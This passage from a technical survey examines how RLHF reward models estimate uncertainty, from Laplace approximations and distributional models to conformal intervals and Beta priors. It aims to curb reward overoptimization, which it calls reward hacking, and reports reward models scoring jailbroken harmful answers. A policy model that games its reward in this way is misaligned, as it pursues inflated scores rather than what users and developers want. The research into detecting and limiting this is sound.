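| (1, 0) | 1/√101 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
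| (0, 1) | 1/√5 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| (0, 3) | 3/√5 | 1.34 | 2.12 |

The reward for the last response is so uncertain because few comparisons involve the second feature and the response lies three times as far out as any of them. Eisenstein and colleagues called for estimates that account for distance from the preference data. This formula does so, but it measures distance only in the features.

The formula also gives high uncertainty when a response separates features that always varied together in the data. Suppose that in all 100 comparisons the preferred response was both one unit longer and one unit more accurate. The uncertainty is again 0.10 for a response that is longer and more accurate, but it is 1.41 for one that is longer and less accurate, because the comparisons don't show whether the labellers preferred length or accuracy.

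### Why only differences count

The Hessian contains only differences between responses, so here too the comparisons do not determine the reward's absolute level. Suppose the example had a third feature that equals 1 for every response to a prompt. This feature cancels out of every Δ, so its entry in H stays at the prior value of 1. The uncertainty of the first response in the table then rises from 0.10 to 1.00, and that of the last from 1.34 to 1.67. The added uncertainty comes from a constant that does not affect which response is better, but it shrinks the gap between the two uncertainties from 1.24 to 0.67. A penalty on u would therefore separate the well-supported response from the doubtful one much less clearly.

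As with ensembles, the constant cancels in the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so the meaningful quantity is the uncertainty of that difference, √((z₁ − z₂)ᵀH⁻¹(z₁ − z₂)). To give a single response an uncertainty, a developer can choose a reference response with features z₀ for each prompt and measure everything from there:

u = √((z − z₀)ᵀH⁻¹(z − z₀))

This sets the reward and the uncertainty of the reference response to zero. The figures in the table implicitly use a reference with features (0, 0). With a reference at (0, 2), the uncertainty of the response at (0, 3) would be 0.45 instead of 1.34, so the choice of reference affects which responses a penalty favours. A typical answer from the reference model is a sensible choice, because the penalty then falls on changes from that answer that the data don't support.

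### Extending the method to LoRA weights

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) applies the Laplace approximation to LoRA adapters throughout the network. The reward is not linear in the adapter weights, so the paper approximates it as linear near the best fit. The uncertainty formula stays the same, except that the gradient of the reward with respect to the adapter weights replaces the features z. The calculation happens after ordinary training and doesn't change the reward model's scores.

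Yang and colleagues tested the method with a 70-million-parameter reward model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model that provided the labels. The policy generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and best-of-n selected among them without new labels or policy training. With the ordinary reward model, the gold reward of the selected responses eventually fell as n grew. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation or the variance improved results considerably, and the variance may have worked slightly better. An ensemble also clearly beat the single model, and applying the Laplace approximation to each member improved it further. The paper plots these results but does not give numbers for the gains. Its conclusion also states that the method works in RLHF, but the results section covers only best-of-n.

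Their formula for combining the two methods treats the members' errors as independent, so it leaves out the shared errors that averaging cannot remove.

### Confidence intervals and the choice of new comparisons

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) calculates confidence intervals for a linear head. Its 95% interval is essentially r ± 1.96u, with u as above but without the prior. To account for differences in labellers' reliability, it multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry model by a scale that depends on the labeller's age, education, familiarity with language models and other traits. A labeller with a scale near zero chooses almost at random. Estimating these scales from the same data as the reward makes the intervals wider.

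In simulations, the intervals contained the true reward 91.7% to 95.3% of the time, and always close to 95% of the time with 600 comparisons. But the simulated rewards were exact weighted sums of known features, so this test cannot show whether a language model's features are good enough.

The real-data experiment used 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset with labellers from 75 countries, and 2,048 features from a frozen 1.3-billion-parameter model. A language model wrote 128 responses to each of 805 prompts, and best-of-n picked the response with the highest lower bound on reward instead of the highest reward. This lower bound is also the lowest reward that any weights in a region around the best fit would give, which links it to worst-case training. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the choices. Selecting by the lower bound raised the average score from 244.3 to 249.7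 with all 128 candidates, and by 1.7 to 5.7 with smaller sets. These gains are about 1% to 2%, reported without error margins. Penalizing distance from the reference model, with no uncertainty estimate, gave an average of 342.5 with 128 candidates, and adding the lower bound raised it by only 3.4.

To get an interval for the difference between two responses' rewards, they add the two variances, arguing that the responses are independent because they come from different language models. This is wrong because the uncertainty is about the weights θ, which both rewards share. In the two-feature example, adding the variances for responses at (0, 3) and (0, 2) gives a standard deviation of 1.61 instead of the correct 0.45, and intervals that are too wide cause real differences to be treated as ties.

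Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, use the reward model's uncertainty to choose which new pairs to label, so their method is not offline. It also doesn't lower any rewards. They apply the Laplace approximation only to the final head of a 70-million-parameter model. The head has about 512 weights, so its Hessian has about 262,000 entries, whereas a Hessian for all 6 million weights they trained would have 36 trillion.

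For each prompt, the policy writes several responses. The algorithm samples a set of rewards from the posterior and pairs the response that has the highest sampled reward with a second response. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how the second response is chosen. At 0, it is the response whose chance of winning is most uncertain, at 1 it is a response that seems strong, and values in between balance the two criteria. Another reward model labels the pair in place of a human.

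After 1,400 labels, the best setting reached 59.7% accuracy, against 56.1% for random pairs, averaged over three runs. After 3,500 labels, the best setting reached 63.5% and random pairs 54.9%, though in a single run. These results are more encouraging than those of Gleave and Irving, who found no benefit from active learning with ensembles. But the best setting in the longer run was 1, which ignores uncertainty when choosing the rival, and choosing purely by uncertainty reached only 58.7%. The random-pair model also did worse with 3,500 labels than with 1,400, which suggests that chance differences between runs are large.

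### Learning a distribution during training

Two methods from 2026 learn the uncertainty during training instead of calculating it afterwards. Both use variational inference, in which the developer picks a simple family of distributions and trains a network to output the member that best approximates the posterior. The loss rewards a good fit to the comparisons and penalises KL divergence from the prior.

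*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model, which describes each response with 1,024 non-negative factors. The reward is a weighted sum of these factors, with non-negative weights shared across all responses. Both the factors and the weights have distributions instead of fixed values, and the design pushes most of them towards zero. This is meant to make the model rely on a few meaningful factors and ignore accidental ones such as length. The method adds about 8% to the training time of a 2-billion-parameter model and about 1% to that of an 8-billion-parameter model.

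Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, rose from 64.5% to 72.5% for a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 40,000 comparisons, while an ensemble reached 65.2%. With only 1,000 comparisons, the new model matched an ordinary one trained on 20,000. An 8-billion-parameter model that was already strong improved much less, from 93.1% to 93.6%.

Duan and colleagues also measured the correlation between reward and response length on a set of hard comparisons in which the worse response is longer and better formatted. The correlation fell from 0.488 to 0.123, but accuracy on this set rose only from 33.6% to 36.3%, so the model still preferred the worse response in most cases.

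They then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO, generating new responses but using no new labels. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy's answers in 50% of comparisons and the starting model's in 22%. The comparison doesn't include a policy trained with an ordinary reward model, which might also have improved. The method's benefits seem to come mainly from better rewards, since the training doesn't subtract uncertainty from the reward.

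*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) presents a reward model that adapts to up to 64 demonstrations in its input, each a pair of responses with a label. For each response it scores, the model outputs a utility and a confidence score. The outputs for two responses define a Beta distribution, which is a distribution over probabilities, for the chance that a labeller prefers the first. The difference in utilities sets the mean through the usual logistic function, and the confidence scores set the concentration, which is higher for a narrower distribution.

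Accuracy on RM-Bench, another test for reward models, rose from 60.5% with one demonstration to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored 70.2% without demonstrations, so the advantage is that the criterion can be changed without retraining. The model also followed demonstrations that favoured harmful or dishonest answers, with up to 89% accuracy.

The confidence score is a doubtful measure of epistemic uncertainty. Hong and colleagues prove that, with a uniform prior, the concentration that minimises the loss for a pair is 2 + 1/w, where w is the weight on the KL penalty. They set w to 0.1 divided by the number of demonstrations, so the optimal concentration is 12 with one demonstration and 162 with 16, whether or not the demonstrations are relevant to the pair. Working through the same loss for a pair on which labellers split evenly gives the same concentration. A network that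 fits its data imperfectly may still assign different confidence to different pairs, but the loss does little to lower its confidence where relevant data are scarce.

For reinforcement learning, the reward is each response's utility multiplied by a positive number that grows with its confidence. Low confidence therefore lowers the reward when utility is positive but raises it when utility is negative, so a bad response can benefit from being uncertain. A 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained with GRPO on this reward solved 53.8% of the problems in the MATH-500 mathematics test, compared with 51.4% when trained with an ordinary reward model and 50.4% when trained with a program that checks the final answer. With a larger KL weight, the result was 50.2%, so the KL weight mattered more than the choice of reward model.

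### Errors in the features

A linear head's uncertainty formula takes the frozen features as given, and the head, like those in a multi-head ensemble, cannot correct for what the features miss. If the features barely distinguish an answer with a real citation from one with an invented citation, more comparisons lower the uncertainty for both answers without helping the head tell them apart. *RewardUQ* found that methods with frozen features did much better when the starting network had already been fine-tuned as a reward model.

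The formula also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, so a linear head is prone to the runaway preference for length that Gao and colleagues describe. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation may not stop it, because the reward and the standard deviation both grow linearly with length. For example, if each unit of length adds 0.5 to the reward and 0.10 to the standard deviation, subtracting two standard deviations leaves a gain of 0.3 per unit at any length. Subtracting a multiple of the variance would eventually stop the growth, because the variance rises with the square of the length.

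Applying the Laplace approximation to LoRA weights relaxes the first assumption, because the features can then vary too. But the approximation covers only small changes around one trained model, so it misses quite different sets of weights that might fit the comparisons equally well and score new responses differently. Ensembles whose members come from separate pretraining runs can reveal some of these alternatives, but they require much more compute.

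## Reward models that predict a distribution

A reward model can also output its uncertainty directly by predicting a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single score. The distribution usually has a mean m and a standard deviation s, and training fits both to the data. This takes one network and one pass per response, with no ensemble or Hessian.

The model learns the spread only from variation in the labels, so the spread mainly measures aleatoric uncertainty, such as disagreement between people. For a response unlike anything in the training data, the model must extrapolate the mean and the spread, and both can be wrong.

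### Disagreement hidden in comparisons

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the spread of the predicted reward distribution to detect "hidden context". Hidden context is anything that affects a label but is not part of the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity or instructions.

"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that when preferences depend on context the reward model can't see, an ordinary reward model ranks responses by how often they would beat other responses and ignores how much people care. In the paper's example, an assistant helps students apply to college. Most users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. The learned reward therefore favours leaving the grant out, even though the information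 matters enormously to the minority who qualify.

Their Gaussian model outputs m and s for each response, and its loss for a comparison is

−log Φ( (m⁺ − m⁻) / √(s⁺² + s⁻²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fraction is the gap between the means divided by the combined noise, so larger spreads pull the predicted preference towards 50%. A second version, the categorical model, assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible rewards. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the chance that a reward drawn for the preferred response exceeds one drawn for the rejected response, with ties counting half. The categorical model can represent a response that one group loves and another hates, which a single bell curve cannot.

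The spread in both versions is aleatoric. Siththaranjan and colleagues stress that it represents hidden context and not a shortage of data, so it need not shrink even with unlimited comparisons. They summarise it for a whole dataset as

r² = variance of m / (variance of m + average of s²)

which is the share of the variation in reward that the responses themselves explain. The rest comes from hidden context.

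They tested this on HH-RLHF, a dialogue dataset from Anthropic in which labellers judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward model's input did not indicate which standard applied. The spread grew when the labels mixed these two conflicting standards. With the Gaussian model, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness half, 0.77 on the harmlessness half and 0.53 on the two combined. With the categorical model, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

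They then scored pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot break its rules. The table compares models trained on the combined data. The 1% quantile is the value that a response's reward exceeds with 99% probability.

| Reward model and score used | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
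| Gaussian, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Gaussian, 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution helped only when the two models scored responses by the bottom of the distribution. When they used the mean, both did worse than the ordinary model. A harmful but useful answer does well by one standard and badly by the other, so its distribution is wide and has a low 1% quantile. Here a developer has a reason to penalise aleatoric uncertainty, because disagreement between the standards can mean that a response is terrible by one the developer cares about, even though it doesn't make the score unreliable.

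### A wider Bradley–Terry model

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, stay closer to the usual loss. Their model, PURM, also outputs m and s, but it keeps the logistic function of the Bradley–Terry model and averages it over the possible rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = average of σ(d), where d is normal with mean m₁ − m₂ and variance s₁² + s₂²

When both spreads are zero, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. The average has no simple formula, so training estimates it from random draws of d.

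The loss narrows the spreads when the means are in the right order and widens them when the order is wrong. If the model scores the preferred response 2 points below the rejected one, the loss is 2.13 with no spread and about 1.1 with a combined standard deviation of 4. Because the spread grows on labels that contradict the means, it again measures label noise.

Sun and colleagues argue that a standard deviation means little until one compares it with the gaps between means. They instead define a response's uncertainty as its average overlap with responses the model has already scored. For two responses the overlap is

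√( 2s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²) ) · exp( −(m₁ − m₂)² / (4(s₁² + s₂²)) )

which is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for distributions far apart. During PPO, they subtract this uncertainty, multiplied by an uncertainty weight λ of 10, from the mean reward.

The overlap depends heavily on the mean, which creates a problem. Suppose all earlier responses have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| New response | Mean | Standard deviation | Overlap | Reward after penalty |
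|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | −10.0 |
| High, narrow spread | 4 | 1 | 0.14 | 2.6 |
| High, wide spread | 4 | 3 | 0.52 | −1.2 |
| Low, narrow spread | −4 | 1 | 0.14 | −5.4 |

The third response is penalized somewhat more than the second because its spread is wider. But the ordinary response gets the largest penalty and falls below even the bad response. Overoptimization produces unusually high scores, which count as fairly certain under this measure because few other responses score similarly. Real rewards vary more than in this example, which weakens the effect but does not remove it.

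The same property makes the tests of PURM's uncertainty hard to interpret. When Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the training labels, the average overlap rose until half were reversed and then fell, as aleatoric uncertainty should. However, with half the labels reversed, neither response is preferred on average, so the means move closer together and the overlap rises even if the spreads never change. Overlap was also higher on mathematics, legal, Chinese and Japanese data than on ordinary chat, which Sun and colleagues present as evidence of epistemic uncertainty. A model that gave all unfamiliar responses similar means would produce the same result.

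PURM gave better results in policy training. The reward model had 8 billion parameters and the policy 3 billion. The policy generated new responses throughout, without new human labels, and GPT-4o mini compared its answers with GPT-4o's. The win rate peaked at 54.7% after 960 steps with PURM, 49.1% after 640 steps with an ordinary reward model, and 50.3% after 896 steps with five-model ensembles. Penalising the standard deviation instead of the overlap worked less well, and raising λ to 50 stopped the policy from learning properly. Sun and colleagues give no error margins for the win rates. Since the overlap penalty also rewards a response for standing apart from the average, the gain may not come entirely from avoiding uncertain rewards.

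### Why comparisons cannot separate the mean from the spread

Any method that learns a spread from comparisons has a more basic problem. In the Gaussian model, the probability that labellers prefer one response to another depends only on the gap between the means relative to the combined noise. If two responses have means of 1 and 0 and each has a standard deviation of 0.5, labellers prefer the first 92% of the time. Doubling the means and standard deviations gives the same 92%, so the two cases can't be distinguished from comparisons of this pair, however many are collected.

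Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) state the general result in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. The Gaussian model has an arbitrary scale as well as the familiar arbitrary constant in the rewards, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. Both the scale and the constant can differ between prompts, so a standard deviation of 2 on one prompt may mean no more uncertainty than a standard deviation of 1 on another.

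With a single pair per prompt, the data constrain the reward distributions even less, because one probability has to determine two means and two standard deviations. Suppose 69% of labellers prefer response A to response B. Both rows of the table fit this percentage, but subtracting one standard deviation from each mean puts B ahead in the first row and A ahead in the second.

| Possible explanation | A: mean, standard deviation | B: mean, standard deviation | A after penalty | B after penalty |
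|---|---|---|---|---|
| People disagree about A | 1, 2 | 0, almost 0 | −1 | 0 |
| People disagree about B | 1, almost 0 | 0, 2 | 1 | −2 |

Comparing more responses to the same prompt would help. Based on the number of unknowns, at least four responses, with many labels on every pair, are needed to determine even the relative sizes of the means and spreads. Most datasets have far fewer comparisons per prompt, so the split between mean and spread depends on how the network generalises from other prompts.

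PURM has the same problem. Its logistic function has a fixed width, so doubling the means and standard deviations no longer leaves the predicted probability exactly unchanged, but different combinations of gap and spread can still give the same probability. A gap of 1 with no spread gives a 73% preference probability, and so does a gap of 2 with a combined standard deviation of about 2.8.

These formulas also treat the two rewards as independent, although the same person judges both responses. If some labellers are generous and others strict, their opinions of each response may vary widely while everyone agrees which one is better. Comparisons would reveal none of that variation. In a related result, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover even the ranking of responses by average utility from comparisons with hidden context.

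### Fixing the scale with anchor labels

Fang and colleagues solve the scale problem by adding labels for individual responses. Each response gets two yes-or-no labels, called anchors, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold t₁ and a high threshold t₂. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of a yes, and z₁ and z₂ are the points at which the cumulative normal distribution reaches them, then

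s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and m = t₁ + s·z₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response passes the low threshold with probability 84% and the high one with probability 50%. Then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the standard deviation s is 2 and the mean m is 1. If the response passed the low threshold 98% of the time instead, z₁ would be about 2, so the mean would still be 1 but the standard deviation would be about 1. The thresholds fix the scale's zero and unit, which comparisons don't do.

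Training combines a comparison loss and an anchor loss. The comparison loss uses the share of labellers who preferred each response, rather than the majority vote. The anchor loss, which has a weight of 0.1, is the usual classification loss for three classes: responses below both thresholds, between them, or above both. In simulations with known rewards and spreads, the anchored model estimated both much more accurately than a Gaussian model trained on comparisons alone, and it kept an advantage with up to 40% of the anchors corrupted.

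On real data, the Gaussian model's means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, and anchors weakened this correlation. With a 3-billion-parameter model trained on about 8,000 comparisons from the MultiPref dataset, anchors also raised benchmark accuracy from the plain Gaussian model's 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%, depending on the source of the anchors.

Fang and colleagues then used these reward models to guide a 1-billion-parameter policy, with a 13-billion-parameter gold model as the judge. In best-of-n with up to 64 responses, the anchored models selected better responses than the others, and scoring by a lower quantile improved selection further. In PPO, where the policy generated new responses, the gold reward soon fell with the plain Gaussian model but stayed high with the anchored models. Predicting a spread that the data don't determine therefore did not prevent overoptimization.

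Existing datasets rarely include anchor labels from people, so the researchers took scores from another reward model or from DeepSeek-V4 language models and placed the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles. These anchors add outside knowledge about quality, which could improve the rewards even if the spread were useless. The proof also assumes that each anchor is a random draw from the range of opinions about a response, but here a single scorer judged each response once. The spread learned from the anchors therefore reflects how hard it is to predict that scorer's verdict, and disagreement among people enters only through the comparisons.

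### Learning the spread from ratings

Ratings on a fixed scale avoid the identifiability problem because each rating applies to a single response on its own. If similar responses get ratings of 2 and 4 equally often, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1, and no other pair of values fits as well. But developers then need a dataset of ratings, either in addition to comparisons or instead of them.

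Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, train on HelpSteer 2, in which each response has ratings for attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. Their 8-billion-parameter model, URM, outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each attribute, and a weighted sum turns the attribute scores into a reward. Its likelihood loss for an attribute with rating R is, up to a constant,

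log s + (R − m)² / (2s²)

A larger spread s reduces the penalty for errors but adds a penalty of its own, so the best value of s matches the typical size of the errors. This spread is aleatoric, at least on responses like those in the training data.

Lou and colleagues also tried drawing a random score from the predicted distribution and penalising its squared distance from the rating. For a rating R and a predicted distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, this loss averages (R − m)² + s², which is always lowest when s is zero. The predicted spread therefore shrank to around 0.01, regardless of how much the ratings actually varied. This version scored higher on reward benchmarks, but they used the likelihood version for their work on uncertainty.

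URME is an ensemble of three uncertainty-aware reward models (URMs), trained with different random seeds to capture epistemic uncertainty. One measure of uncertainty is the largest gap between the members' rewards, which reflects disagreement between the models. The other is the largest spread that any member predicts, which is still mainly a prediction of how much ratings vary.

Both measures were higher on multiplication problems, which stood in for unfamiliar data, than on familiar examples. This was an easy test because the familiar examples came from the training set and the researchers had picked ones with consistent scores. Better evidence comes from 2,000 held-out prompts, where the reward models evaluated responses more accurately after the researchers removed the uncertain ones.

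The single URM's spread was also useful in training. In one experiment, a policy wrote new responses to 8,000 prompts per round, URM ranked them, and DPO trained on the resulting pairs. With all the pairs, URM guided the policy poorly and sometimes made it worse. With only the less uncertain half, the policy did better than one trained with a reward model recommended for that policy. In PPO without an uncertainty penalty, the trained policy beat its starting model in 60.2% of comparisons. It won more often when responses above an uncertainty threshold lost reward, but the threshold mattered because a strict one left few responses to learn from. Lou and colleagues attribute these gains to removing unfamiliar responses, but the experiments don't separate unfamiliar responses from those with noisy ratings.

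A bell curve cannot show whether ratings lean to one side or form two groups. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, therefore predicts 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%, for each of 19 rated attributes. Training uses the pinball loss, which for quantile level τ is

τ · (R − q) if the rating R is above the prediction q, and (1 − τ) · (q − R) if it is below

In quantile regression at the 5% level, the loss penalizes a prediction that is too high 19 times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount. The average loss is therefore lowest when the prediction is the value that only 5% of ratings fall below. The 361 quantile predictors are linear and use frozen features from an 8-billion-parameter reward model. A small gating network, trained on comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, then weights each attribute based on the prompt.

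Dorka's method explicitly models aleatoric uncertainty and outputs a distribution that can show conflicting preferences as separate peaks. But it hides some conflicts when it combines attributes, because it averages their 5% quantiles, then their 10% quantiles, and so on. If a response is certain to score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and both count equally, every combined quantile is 0.5, so the response appears mediocre with no uncertainty. The spread reflects disagreement within attributes but not conflict between them, and conflict between attributes is what lowered the scores of jailbroken answers in the tests by Siththaranjan and colleagues.

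To discourage bad answers, Dorka trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on the average of −exp(−a·r) over the predicted rewards r, where a sets the aversion to low rewards. With a at 1, a guaranteed reward of 0.5 is worth −0.61, while an even chance of 0 or 1 is worth −0.68. Compared with a policy trained on the mean reward, this policy had higher 5% to 25% reward quantiles and a similar mean. Dorka used the same reward model for training and evaluation, so the experiment does not show whether people would see fewer bad answers.

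### Calibrated intervals and their limits

Predicted quantiles can be wrong even on familiar data. For example, the band between a model's 5% and 95% quantiles may contain only 80% of the real ratings. Conformal prediction corrects such errors by checking the model on labelled examples it was not trained on. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a quantile reward model called UARM, which also learns from ratings with the pinball loss. UARM uses the median as the reward and the width of an interval around it as the uncertainty.

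Suppose the quantiles divide the range of possible rewards into 20 slices, each with a predicted probability of 5%, and the goal is an interval that contains the rating 90% of the time.

1. Before training, set aside some rated responses for calibration, say 99. Pan and colleagues set aside 20% of the training data.
2. For each calibration response, find the narrowest block of one slice, of two adjacent slices, and so on. Record how many slices the block needs before it contains the actual rating.
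3. Sort the 99 counts and take the 90th smallest. A perfect model would need about 18 slices. If the answer is 19, the model was overconfident.
4. For every new response, use the narrowest block of 19 slices as the interval.

Every response has the same number of slices, but the slices are wider where the model predicts more variation, so the interval's width differs between responses.

The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new response comes from the same pool as the calibration responses, its count is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so at least 90% of the time it is among the lowest 90 and the interval contains the rating. The guarantee holds even if the reward model is bad, but a bad model will have wide intervals.

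The 90% coverage is an average over responses, so the intervals could contain 95% of ratings on nine tenths of the prompts and only 45% on the rest. Pan and colleagues also prove that coverage approaches 90% for almost every individual response as the data grow, but only if the predicted quantiles converge to the true ones and the ratings for each response have a single peak. The second condition fails when a response divides people into two camps.

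UARM uses the intervals to change the advantages in GRPO. It converts each interval's width into a noise variance nᵢ and subtracts the group's average noise from the variance of its rewards, which leaves an estimate V of the real variation in quality. Each response's advantage becomes

V / (V + nᵢ) · (rᵢ − group average) / √V

so responses with wide intervals have less influence. In the paper's example, a policy writes four answers to a request for a brief tip. A good answer scores 8 and a long, repetitive one scores 20. The group average is 9, and ordinary GRPO gives the two answers advantages of −0.15 and 1.66. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 for the repetitive answer and 1 for the others. The formula cuts the repetitive answer's advantage to 0.40, but the good answer's advantage falls to −0.22. The doubtful score still counts fully in the group average, so the method weakens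 the push towards the bad answer without correcting the push away from the good one.

The conversion from width to noise is also wrong. For a normal distribution, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side, but the paper divides the full width by 1.645, which makes every standard deviation twice as large as it should be. If the average noise then exceeds the variance of the rewards, V drops to almost zero and the policy learns almost nothing from the group.

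Pan and colleagues state in the abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking and improves alignment, but their experiments cover only reward prediction on fixed data. They leave broad tests of downstream training to future work. On the half of the test responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty under each method, UARM's predictions explained 54% of the variation in ratings on HelpSteer, 79% on UltraFeedback and 98.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best alternatives reached 53%, 77% and 95.5%, and a model without uncertainty estimates, scored on a random half, reached 36%, 56% and 85%. These figures depend on both how accurate the predicted rewards are and which responses were selected, and they do not measure how often the intervals contained the actual rating.

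The coverage guarantee does not hold during policy training. The calibration responses come from the original dataset, while GRPO scores responses from a policy that keeps changing to earn higher rewards. A new response no longer comes from the same pool, so its place in the sorted list is no longer random, and the real coverage could be 85% or 20%. If the policy starts adding needless apologies and the calibration set contains none, the procedure does not widen a narrow interval around a mistaken score. Giving more weight to the calibration responses that the policy is most likely to write can correct for a moderate change, but no weighting can correct for a kind of response missing from the calibration set. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift may make the intervals unreliable, and propose recalibrating during training. That would require new ratings of the policy's responses,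 which are not available in offline learning.

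## Rewards for responses that were rarely compared

The number of comparisons behind a score is a simple guide to how much to trust it. A response that won 80 of 100 comparisons is very probably better than average, while one that won its only two may have been lucky. *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) builds a complete method on this idea, from the reward model to the trained policy. The method, Uncertainty-Aware Preference-based Reinforcement Learning (UA-PbRL), is mainly for robots. People compare trajectories, which are recorded sequences of a robot's states and actions. In a smaller test on language models, the items compared are responses.

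### Why two wins can earn an infinite reward

Suppose every opponent is average, with a reward of 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an item with reward r wins two comparisons out of two with probability σ(r)², which is 0.25 when r is 0, 0.91 when r is 3 and 0.9999 when r is 10. Increasing r always makes this record more probable, so r has no finite maximum likelihood estimate. As Newman (2022) notes in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, anything that wins all its comparisons gets infinite strength. An item that wins 80 of 100 comparisons gets a reward of log(80/20) = 1.39, so it ranks below the item that won both of its comparisons.

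A reward network shares its weights between items, so it can't send one item's reward to infinity independently of the others, but the loss still pushes in that direction.

### Imaginary wins and losses

A prior stops the runaway. Let φ = σ(r) be the probability that an item beats an average one. UA-PbRL gives φ a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, whose density is proportional to φ^(a−1) · (1 − φ)^(b−1). Rewriting this as a density over r multiplies it by φ(1 − φ), the slope of φ with respect to r, which gives

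φ^a · (1 − φ)^b

This is also the probability of *a* wins and *b* losses against average opponents, so the prior acts like imaginary comparisons added to the real ones. Newman had used one win and one loss for each item, which corresponds to Beta(1, 1), where every value of φ is equally likely.

Multiplying the prior by the Bradley–Terry likelihood gives the maximum a posteriori (MAP) objective, which the best rewards maximise:

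Π σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)^(wᵢⱼ) · Π φᵢ^(aᵢ) · (1 − φᵢ)^(bᵢ)

The first product runs over pairs and the second over items, and wᵢⱼ is the number of times item i beat item j. If all opponents stay at reward 0, the solution is the log of the ratio of total wins to total losses, counting both real and imaginary ones. With a fixed Beta(2, 2) prior, an item that won both of its comparisons gets log(4/2) = 0.69 and one that won 80 of 100 gets log(82/22) = 1.32, so the better-tested item now ranks higher.

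The prior pulls every reward towards the average, so it also raises rewards that were too low. The reward for an item that lost its only two comparisons rises from minus infinity to −0.69, and an item with no comparisons gets 0. Pessimism about rarely compared items has to come from a later stage.

### The update rule and its convergence

Real opponents are not all average, and their rewards are unknown too. UA-PbRL therefore adapts an iteration from Newman. With v = exp(r) as an item's strength, each update replaces vᵢ with

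[ aᵢ/(vᵢ + 1) + Σ wᵢⱼ·vⱼ/(vᵢ + vⱼ) ] / [ bᵢ/(vᵢ + 1) + Σ wⱼᵢ/(vᵢ + vⱼ) ]

where both sums run over the opponents j. Wins raise the numerator and losses raise the denominator. If every opponent has strength 1, all the fractions share the factor 1/(vᵢ + 1), which cancels, and one update gives the answers above.

Xu and colleagues prove that the iteration converges to the maximum of the MAP objective from any starting point, whenever a maximum exists. They show that updating one item never lowers the objective, and raises it unless the update leaves that item's reward unchanged. The proof assumes that items are updated one at a time, because updating them all at once can prevent convergence. Suppose two items met four times and the first won three, so that without a prior the ratio of their strengths should be 3. Starting from equal strengths, updating only the first item gives 3 immediately,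 but updating both at once makes the ratio alternate between 9 and 1 forever. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026) shows that the version without a prior can fail in this way on larger problems too. Adding one imaginary win and one imaginary loss for each item is enough to make the two-item example converge.

The theorem applies to a table in which each item has its own adjustable reward. UA-PbRL runs a limited number of updates and then fits a neural network to the results, and the theorem does not guarantee what that network learns.

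### A prior that has already seen the data

The method derives the Beta parameters, a and b, from the same comparisons that enter the likelihood. In the simplest version, a and b start at 1, each win adds 1 to a, and each loss adds 1 to b. For larger problems, a network predicts a and b from the trajectory. The update rule then adds the wins and losses again, so every comparison counts twice.

| Prior | 2 wins from 2 | 80 wins from 100 |
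|---|---|---|
| None (maximum likelihood) | infinite | 1.39 |
| Fixed Beta(2, 2) | 0.69 | 1.32 |
| Fixed Beta(1, 1) | 1.10 | 1.35 |
| Beta(1, 1) plus the item's own record | 1.61 | 1.37 |

In the last row, the lucky item ranks first again because its two wins count as four against a single imaginary loss. Double counting also exaggerates confidence, making the posterior standard deviation about 30% too small for a well-tested item. Fitting one shared prior to all the items would largely avoid both problems, since no single item's record would have much influence on it.

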